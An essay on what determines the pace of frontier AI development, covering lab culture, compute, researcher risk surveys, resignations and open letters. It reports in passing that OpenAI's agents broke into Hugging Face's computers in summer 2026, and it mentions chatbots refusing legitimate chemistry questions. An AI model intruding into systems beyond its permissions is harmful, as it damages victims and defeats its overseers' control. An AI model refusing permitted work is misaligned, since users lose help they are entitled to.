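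A lab willing to spend ten times as much gains 1.8 years, and one willing to spend a hundred times as much gains 3.7. A factor of ten is a reasonable estimate for GPT-3. Five months after GPT-3 was announced, the largest comparable model from any other developer was still Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3.

The rivals did catch up in about that time. In a follow-up from May 2022, Gwern noted that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that both of Google's labs were now prioritising scale. DeepMind had moved even faster. Its paper on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher dates the model to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, although DeepMind published nothing about it for another year.

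One of Gwern's own predictions from 2020 fared badly. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. A single good demonstration was enough to overcome the lack of conviction he had considered incurable. Culture can't hold a lab back for long if it changes within a year of seeing a rival succeed.

The quick recovery doesn't show how long the other labs would have waited without GPT-3. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be made, since a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to it. DeepMind knew from GPT-3 that the problem had an answer when it started Gopher, so Gopher's seven months are only a minimum for how far OpenAI's bet brought large language models forward. Nobody has a good way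 to estimate the maximum.

### Whether worried researchers sped up the field

Amodei was already concerned about the dangers of AI when he helped lead the work on GPT-3. He left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Critics of Anthropic argue that he and his colleagues did more than almost anyone to speed up the AI development they feared. They say that without the group's work on scaling, a product like ChatGPT might not have appeared when it did.

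Some of his defenders accept that he made language models arrive sooner but think this was good. Chips would have kept getting cheaper whether or not anyone was training large models on them. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, a lab that starts scaling four years later can buy four times as much with the same starting budget. It would then move through the early, relatively harmless models much faster, and people would have less time to study each one. On this view, starting early means advanced AI arrives sooner but develops more gradually.

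The critics reply that the number of chips wasn't fixed in advance. After ChatGPT, Nvidia and its suppliers invested far more in designing and making AI chips, so labs now have much more compute than they would have had without the boom.

Both sides agree that GPT-3 made language models arrive earlier, but they disagree about whether it also brought forward the more powerful systems that come later. If early scaling only used up a stock of cheap chips that was accumulating anyway, those systems would arrive at about the same time. The critics have the stronger case here. Training compute grows fivefold a year, much faster than chip prices could plausibly fall, and most of the difference comes from money that investors would not have spent without seeing impressive models. The defenders could still be right about whether the earlier start made AI more dangerous, which is a separate question.

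The dispute also makes it harder to use a simple scale from bold to cautious, because people who expected AI to become very powerful had reason both to fear it and to believe that larger models would work.

### From ideas to trained models

Labs that make the same bet can carry it out at different speeds. *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) is one of the few detailed accounts of daily work at a frontier lab. French-Owen, a co-founder of the data company Segment, spent about a year as an engineer at OpenAI while it grew from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000.

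When French-Owen arrived at OpenAI and asked for the next quarter's roadmap, he learned there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, existed before the company decided to launch one. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, two arrived the next day. French-Owen thought it remarkable that such a large company could change direction so quickly, and said that Google clearly couldn't.

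A team of about 17 people built Codex in seven weeks, from the first line of code to the launch, often working until midnight and on weekends. The previous November, OpenAI had set itself the goal of launching a coding agent, so the seven weeks cover only the final sprint. The team also relied on existing models and on tools other groups had built. It turned a model into a product quickly, but that is easier than making a more capable model.

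The same habits had drawbacks. French-Owen found half a dozen software libraries that did the same job, and automated tests that broke often. Researchers worked on whatever interested them, so they tended to ignore problems that seemed boring or already solved. A lab like this may find a new idea quickly and still be slow at the dull engineering that a large training run requires. He describes such a run as mostly keeping a giant distributed computer system working and tracking down strange faults.

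The formula discussed earlier, in which a lab's pace depends on its research compute, has no term for working habits. They could enter as a factor *h*, the progress a lab makes with a given amount of research compute:

$$\text{pace} \propto h\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}\,\phi(F)$$

When *ε* is one half, a lab that raises *h* by 20 percent speeds up as much as one that acquires 44 percent more compute, because 1.2 squared is 1.44. Modest improvements in how people choose and run experiments could therefore be worth as much to a large lab as billions of dollars in chips. But nobody has measured *h* at two labs and compared the results, so the size of the effect is unknown.

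Some evidence suggests that a lab doesn't need one particular set of habits to reach the frontier. French-Owen saw a three-way race between OpenAI, which he thought focused on consumers, Anthropic, which focused on businesses, and Google, which focused on solid infrastructure and data. If such different companies can all reach the frontier, what they have in common probably matters more, and the most obvious thing they share is enormous spending on chips. He writes that nearly every other cost at OpenAI was negligible by comparison. The GPUs for one minor Codex feature cost as much as Segment's entire infrastructure.

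Google has tried to change its habits too. In a February 2025 memo, Brin recommended that employees come to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity, Fortune (2025) reported. That November, analysts praised Google's Gemini 3 model, and in December OpenAI declared a "code red", its highest level of alert, to improve ChatGPT. This sequence fits the idea that working harder helped, but it fits equally well with the idea that a company with Google's chips and researchers was always going to catch up once it tried.

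### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google's reluctance to release a chatbot is the standard example of a lab losing its lead through caution. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which carried a Wall Street Journal investigation, Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, began the project on the side around 2018. His chatbot, Meena, was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Google described it in a research paper in 2020, and the team then asked to release it, at least in a limited form. Management refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager at the time.

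Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined the project. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas also tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google ran experiments but never offered a public demo. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked them to stay but didn't promise to release the chatbot, and they left in late 2021 to found their own company, Character.

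Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the idea after his claims caused controversy inside Google. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. At a Google staff meeting soon afterwards, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that it had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. About ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect.

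The people involved talked about bias, false statements and embarrassment, and fear of advanced AI played little part. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler. Google's executives also worried about search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* describes an established company protecting its business, reputation and customer relationships.

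That makes it hard to separate culture from self-interest. A company with a very profitable search engine has good commercial reasons to avoid releasing a program that invents facts. OpenAI had no such business to protect, yet it at first withheld GPT-2 from the public for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Google was not always cautious, either. Brin said his mistake with Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, was trying to sell them before they were cheap and polished enough. Google's history therefore contains evidence for both a cautious culture, in LaMDA, and a reckless one, in Glass.

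It also isn't certain that LaMDA would have succeeded. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, called it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. But a Google spokesman told the Journal that there is a large gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely rely on every day. Events in early 2023 partly supported his point. Google and Microsoft both showed chatbots that made factual errors, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations after its chatbot gave disturbing replies.

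The refusals delayed public access by up to three years. They delayed the model itself much less, because the team kept training it throughout. Any effect on the pace of research was indirect. Google lost two of its best researchers, and in 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a deal with Character that brought them back. It also gave up several years of feedback from users. Perhaps most importantly, investors didn't see what a chatbot could do until OpenAI showed them.

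### Four labs compared

The comparison between Google and OpenAI has an advantage over most stories about culture because Gwern described the labs' cultures in advance. He wrote in 2020 that Google's labs had the chips, budgets and people to overtake OpenAI but were too set in their ways to try until it was too late. ChatGPT's release two years later appeared to prove him right. But by the end of 2025, Gemini 3 was out, OpenAI was on high alert, and his prediction that Google would act too late looked wrong. Google had been making its own AI chips for about 12 years, and Brin said that few companies had data centres on the same scale. He credited this investment and years of neural network research for Google's ability to compete at the frontier.

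OpenAI's early lead was also partly due to talent and ideas from its rival, Google. Sutskever had worked at Google before joining OpenAI, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on a method that Google had published. Luck may have contributed too, since OpenAI made several bets in those years, including on robotics and video games, and people remember the one that worked.

Meta is the usual example of a company that spent heavily on AI and got poor results for the money. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that it would own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, more than almost any other buyer. Its Llama 3.1 model, released that July, came close to the best models of the time. But Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. That June, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief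 executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab.

Meta's culture might explain why it didn't lead despite its many chips. Gwern had dismissed its lab as uninterested in scaling in 2020, and its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had long argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. But Meta released Llama 3.1, a good model, only nine months before Llama 4, a bad one, and culture changes too slowly to easily explain such a quick decline. Several of the researchers behind the first Llama had left by then. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, so its AI researchers had fewer than its total stock suggests. Meta's record through mid-2025 shows that chips alone aren't enough to lead, but not what else Meta needed.

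DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by a hedge fund, seems to show the reverse. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent. Meta had reported 11 times as many hours, 30.8 million on H100s, for the largest Llama 3.1 model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat that model on most benchmarks.

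Some of that factor is due to timing. V3 came out five months later, and at a rate of 3.5-fold a year, methods would have improved 1.7-fold by then. That leaves a factor of about 6.5. Much of the rest probably comes from a design choice. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, while Meta chose a conventional design that uses all of them because it wanted stable training. Google had published work on designs like DeepSeek's years before, so the idea was available to everyone. DeepSeek's willingness to take a technical risk seems to have saved it a lot of compute.

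DeepSeek's results also have less flattering explanations. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models, an inexpensive way for a follower to catch up. DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure also excludes earlier research and failed experiments, as the company stated.

DeepSeek is widely admired for its inventive culture, but it considered compute its main constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and had never been money. In its paper on V3.2, a model from late 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to scale up.

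| Lab | Compute compared with rivals | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 to 2023 | less than Google | first with GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Google's methods and former staff, little to lose, luck |
| Google, 2020 to 2025 | among the most of any company | late with a chatbot, level by late 2025 | a search business to protect |
| Meta, 2024 to mid-2025 | among the most of any company | close to the frontier, then further behind | chips needed for other products, departures |
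| DeepSeek, 2024 to 2025 | much less than American labs | close behind at low training cost | published methods, possible copying, a later start |

These cases give modest support to the middle version of the claim, that culture helps explain which lab reaches a capability first. They cover only four labs, which also differ in many other ways. The gaps between labs were also short. OpenAI's advantage over Google lasted a few years at most, and DeepSeek stayed close behind without taking a clear lead.

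Brin would object to treating compute as the only alternative explanation, since he argued at Stanford that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling over the past decade. Ho and colleagues found that scaling contributed more from 2012 to 2023. Google's experience also fits poorly with Brin's view, because the company had the transformer first but failed to scale it and fell behind.

### Who is first, and when

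The main objection to the cultural account is that chips and money determine how early a model can be built, and culture determines only which lab builds it first. Without a lab willing to spend ten times as much as its rivals, another lab would have built the same model 1.8 years later.

Gwern wrote the best-known argument for conviction, but he also supplies the best evidence for this objection. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AI would advance slowly until ordinary researchers could afford enough computing power, at around $1,000. He expected affordable machines to match the brainpower of lizards and mice in the 2010s and of humans in the 2020s. In 2012 a graduate student set off the boom in neural networks with AlexNet, an image-recognition program he trained on two graphics cards that listed for $500 each. Moravec's dates held up well, even though he made his forecast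 before OpenAI or DeepMind existed.

But his reasoning also assumes that the people with money would remain sceptical of AI. He thought supercomputers with enough power would exist much earlier, but their owners would reserve them for prestigious work such as physics simulations, so AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines. A government or company that believed in neural networks could have started before chips became cheap.

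The other reply is that early believers changed the inputs. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations, then created a for-profit subsidiary to raise investment for larger models. Gwern described the intended cycle, in which a larger model does something impressive and attracts money for a still larger one. After ChatGPT, the whole industry, including Google, entered that cycle.

How much this matters depends on how long the boom would otherwise have taken to begin. Suppose compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year before the boom and 3 a year afterwards, and that one lab's boldness starts the boom two years early. At every later date the industry then has four times as much compute as it would have had, because it gained a factor of two in each of the two years. At the faster growth rate, a factor of four is worth about 15 months. More generally, starting the boom earlier by a time *T*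 brings later milestones forward by

$$T\left(1-\frac{g_0}{g_1}\right)$$

where *g₀* and *g₁* are the logarithmic growth rates before and after the boom begins. In this model the gain is always less than *T*. It shrinks further once power plants and chip factories limit growth, because the followers catch up while the leaders wait. So culture can affect when advanced AI arrives as well as who builds it, but by no more than the time it would have taken someone else to start the boom.

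If OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT, another lab's chatbot would probably have caught investors' attention within a year or two. By the end of 2022, Google was running LaMDA internally, Character had released its own chatbot, and Anthropic had a model that it was holding back.

The answer is much less clear for the original bet on scale. Character's founders had come from Google and Anthropic's from OpenAI, and all of these groups had seen GPT-3 work, so they aren't independent evidence of what would have happened without it. A lab also needed leaders with an unfashionable belief, researchers who could act on it and someone willing to pay. OpenAI had all three in 2020, and perhaps no other lab did. But the cost of the experiment was falling 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $5 million in 2020 would have cost about $400,000 in 2022 and little more than $30,000 in 2024, when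 a university group could have found the result by chance, without any great conviction.

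## How researchers' concern about risk affects the schedule

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers don't want AI to develop more slowly. Those who do could in principle delay a model they fear, because labs can't train one without researchers. They could turn down the job, refuse particular work, resign, protest in public, or persuade their managers to wait.

### How worried researchers are

AI Impacts runs the best-known regular survey of the field. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

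Each respondent gets one of three similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a paper on the previous round, gives their wording. The general version asks for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second adds a 100-year limit, and the third asks how likely it is that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome.

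The median answer to the general question was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance. Answers varied widely, though. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile was only 1 percent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

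The median for the general question was 5 percent in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 researchers. The doubling from 5 to 10 percent exaggerates the change in opinion, because people asked for a probability like this tend to pick round numbers, and a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The three versions of the question already had medians of 5 or 10 percent in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on that survey, reported with their colleagues that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

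AI Impacts also asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In the latest round, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 percent. Concern about risk was only loosely connected to wanting a slower pace. About half of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, but only a third wanted to go slower, so at least about a third of those who saw that much danger must have preferred the current pace or a faster one. Many of them probably want more safety research instead, which 72 percent of respondents supported.

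Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that supports his concern, since only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer freely. Both results can be accurate, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 10 percent when asked and still rarely think about it. Such a person is unlikely to quit a job over the risk.

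The survey also probably under-represents the people whose views most affect the schedule. Frontier labs publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so fewer of their staff are invited. Outsiders know their views mostly from individuals who chose to speak. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate along with higher ones, including about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

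Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former lab employees and has published 12 of them. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some people inside the labs are very worried, but they don't show what a typical engineer there thinks.

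Opinion may also have changed since December 2024. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers that summer. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The poll is small and its question differs from the one AI Impacts used, so it is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

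### Refusing the work or leaving

Suppose a share *q* of a lab's researchers leave and the lab needs *m* months to replace them. If its pace is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power *α*, the departures delay its next model by

$$m\left(1-(1-q)^{\alpha}\right)\ \text{months}$$

Nobody has measured *α* at a frontier lab. The table assumes that it is one half and that replacements take six months.

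| Researchers who leave | Delay |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2 hours |
| 1 percent | 1 day |
| 10 percent | 9 days |
| 34 percent | 5 weeks |

The last row shows the effect of everyone who prefers a slower pace leaving at once, assuming lab staff hold the same views as the survey's respondents. Even with *α* at 1, where losing a third of the staff cuts the pace by a third, the delay would be about two months. A large coordinated walkout could slow progress more than the table suggests, because a few researchers contribute far more than the average and labs would struggle to find replacements if they all lost staff together. But people who leave one frontier lab often join another, in which case the field as a whole loses almost nothing.

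This kind of leverage is also shrinking. METR thinks AI assistance already accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and a lab depends less on any particular person when its models do more of the research.

Employees' refusal to do a specific task has worked at least once. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. The contract was small compared with Google's business, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. There is no known case of a lab cancelling a frontier training run because its staff refused to work on it.

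Worried employees disagree about whether to leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduces a statement by Irving, who argues that nobody should currently be doing capability research at a frontier lab, because each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz doesn't yet agree but says he is less sure than he was two weeks earlier.

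#### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike explained on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get the compute it needed. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told the magazine that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI had gone.

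There is no sign that these departures delayed a model. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Sutskever said he was leaving, and released o1, its first reasoning model, in September. Most of the people who left worked on safety, so their departures had little effect on capability research. But OpenAI did lose some of the people most likely to ask for a delay. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence.

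#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was a capability researcher, so his departure was a more direct refusal. He resigned on 8 September 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), after three years of pretraining work at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, the two labs' cultures differed considerably in their level of concern, but both labs were moving as fast as they could.

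Coxon's post got far more attention than most resignations. Hubinger publicly agreed with his concern, as did Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks the resignation had prepared the public to listen. But the reasons Amodei gave were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The resignation may have affected when he published, but there is no evidence that it changed the schedule of any training run.

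### Competing for worried recruits

Researchers can also influence labs they decline to join. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

Amodei has hired thousands of people and should know what they tell him, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and the story makes his own company look good. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals might then overestimate how much safety matters to recruits, although he thinks the effect is usually good.

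The most widely quoted figures on staff moving between labs come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment data. It found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's appeal to the autonomy it gives employees and the popularity of its Claude models among developers. The figures don't establish that safety drew people to Anthropic, which was also growing quickly and had many jobs to fill.

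People online disagree about whether cautious labs have an advantage in hiring. One side says most strong researchers want to build advanced AI with some care, so a lab that openly dismissed safety would gain nothing. The other expects ambitious young engineers to avoid labs with a lot of compliance work. SignalFire's figures at least show that a reputation for caution hasn't stopped Anthropic from hiring.

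Recruitment could slow AI development or speed it up. If a practice takes time, such as an extra month of testing, and rivals copy it to attract staff, the whole field slows down. But rivals have more reason to copy practices that impress candidates and take little time or money. The lab with the best reputation also gets more good researchers, which speeds up its work.

### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs didn't, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

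No major lab announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. So at least one training run of the kind the signatories wanted to stop continued through the six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't attribute this to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared and launched it in July.

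Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. Models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about this from current models. By this reasoning, someone worried about risk would support a delay only if the extra time were useful.

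Two months after the call for a pause, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request for delay, which helps explain why people competing to build the technology could sign it.

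#### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs and others published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked for preparations to make a later slowdown possible, not for an immediate pause.

The signatories include Drake Thomas of Anthropic and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Thomas gives a very approximate estimate of 40 percent for the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. He would use the extra time to study what happens inside models, build up independent auditing and investigate cases of bad behaviour by AI. Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows have a temporary slowdown in mind, and that progress would still be much faster than today. Mowshowitz says the signatories mostly want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents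 do, but the opponents don't expect the extreme acceleration that the signatories want to be able to prevent.

If AI doesn't speed up that much, the signatories could get everything they asked for without any model arriving later. So the letter can't be judged by whether it delayed a model in its first months. OpenAI paused some training that August, but cited security as the reason.

The letter's language spread quickly among company leaders. Amodei used its name in the title of his September essay and linked to it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed the industry needs to pace the frontier and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. Alberto reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*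 notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk's reply was three words long, and he had started a lab after supporting the 2023 pause.

### Boards and chief executives

On paper, a board can overrule a chief executive. OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

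Altman's firing shows why it is hard to veto a particular model, even though the board didn't fire him over a specific safety decision. The employees could take their skills to a company with plenty of chips, and many stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The clearest change to the schedule was minor. OpenAI postponed its store for custom chatbots from November to January, saying unexpected things had kept it busy.

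A written promise to stop is another kind of veto. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that their companies had each promised to halt or pause development under certain conditions, and demanded that they do so. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had just applied its "critical" threshold to Astra and locked the model down, but it didn't want an extended pause. The company decides for itself whether its conditions for stopping have been met, and it can rewrite them.

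A worried chief executive has the most direct control over the schedule, because he can change the research share or postpone a training run without asking anyone to resign or sign a letter. Anthropic's reported six-week delay to its next pretraining run came after Amodei called for a slower pace, so it is the best candidate for a case where a chief executive's concern changed the schedule. Altman told his staff that he was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

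Leaders can be worried for years without slowing down. Amodei worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, and Coxon says that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private, yet the industry still accelerated. The incidents of summer 2026 and signs that AI was speeding up its own development seem to have changed leaders' behaviour more than a general belief that AI is dangerous did.

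In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to relying on chief executives at all. He points out that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who have paid for growth will expect it, and a leader who disappoints them may lose the power to slow development.

### When fear speeds AI up

The largest effect of concern about risk may have been to create more labs. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the greatest risk of the century. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control such a powerful technology. Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they wanted a lab that took safety more seriously. Sutskever's company is called Safe Superintelligence.

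When most experts thought human-level AI was decades away, the people who feared it were often those who believed it could be built sooner, and that belief also made them willing to found and fund labs. If they distrusted whoever was ahead, starting a competitor seemed responsible, but each new competitor gave the others another reason to hurry. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, had helped DeepMind get funding and had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

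Safety research has had a similar effect. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly to make it safer. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract the public. Christiano has argued that his research did little to speed up the arrival of chatbots, because simpler techniques worked nearly as well at the time.

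A small acceleration would be enough to outweigh the delays so far. Suppose, as before, that compute grew 1.5-fold a year before the AI boom and threefold a year after it began. Starting the boom ten weeks earlier would then bring later milestones forward by about six weeks, the same length of time that Anthropic reportedly postponed its pretraining run. If founders worried about risk brought the boom forward by more than ten weeks, that postponement hasn't made up for it, even if we generously assume that every other lab waited too. Ten weeks seems a low estimate, given how much OpenAI did to start the boom.

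Amodei replies that labs like his change how AI is built. If several companies are going to develop it anyway, he argues, a careful one can publish safety methods, set an example and push the rest to match it, which he calls a "race to the top". Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 linking its safety measures to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. When Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access in 2026, Altman promised to do the same.

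Amodei concedes that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefits don't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and because Amodei also admits that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei's defenders can answer that a delay is worth more now than it would have been in 2020, since researchers now have models worth studying. That may justify having built the labs, but it concerns how dangerous AI will be rather than when it will arrive. Anthropic's example delays AI only if the practices that rivals copy take up enough time or compute to slow those rivals down.

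## What safety measures cost in money, computing power and time

Labs have begun to publish how much money, computing power or time some of their safety practices take. The figures range from about 1 percent of the compute needed to serve a model to several months of waiting before a release. A demanding measure doesn't necessarily delay frontier development, because customers often bear the burden.

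### Three kinds of alignment tax

Paul Christiano popularised the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk. The tax is whatever a lab gives up by building a system that reliably does what people intend instead of the most capable system its chips allow. At best the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to build an unreliable system. At worst no amount of money buys a reliable system, so the choice is between a dangerous AI and none. Christiano expected something in between, in which case researchers can try to lower the tax and everyone else can try to get labs to accept it.

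Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned. A development tax includes the extra staff time, compute and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to use.

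A safety measure that worsens a released model's performance mostly hurts customers. If a chatbot refuses some legitimate questions about chemistry, the lab's own researchers can still use a version that answers them. Similarly, delaying a release slows frontier development only if the lab also keeps the model out of its own research, or loses enough revenue that it must buy fewer chips.

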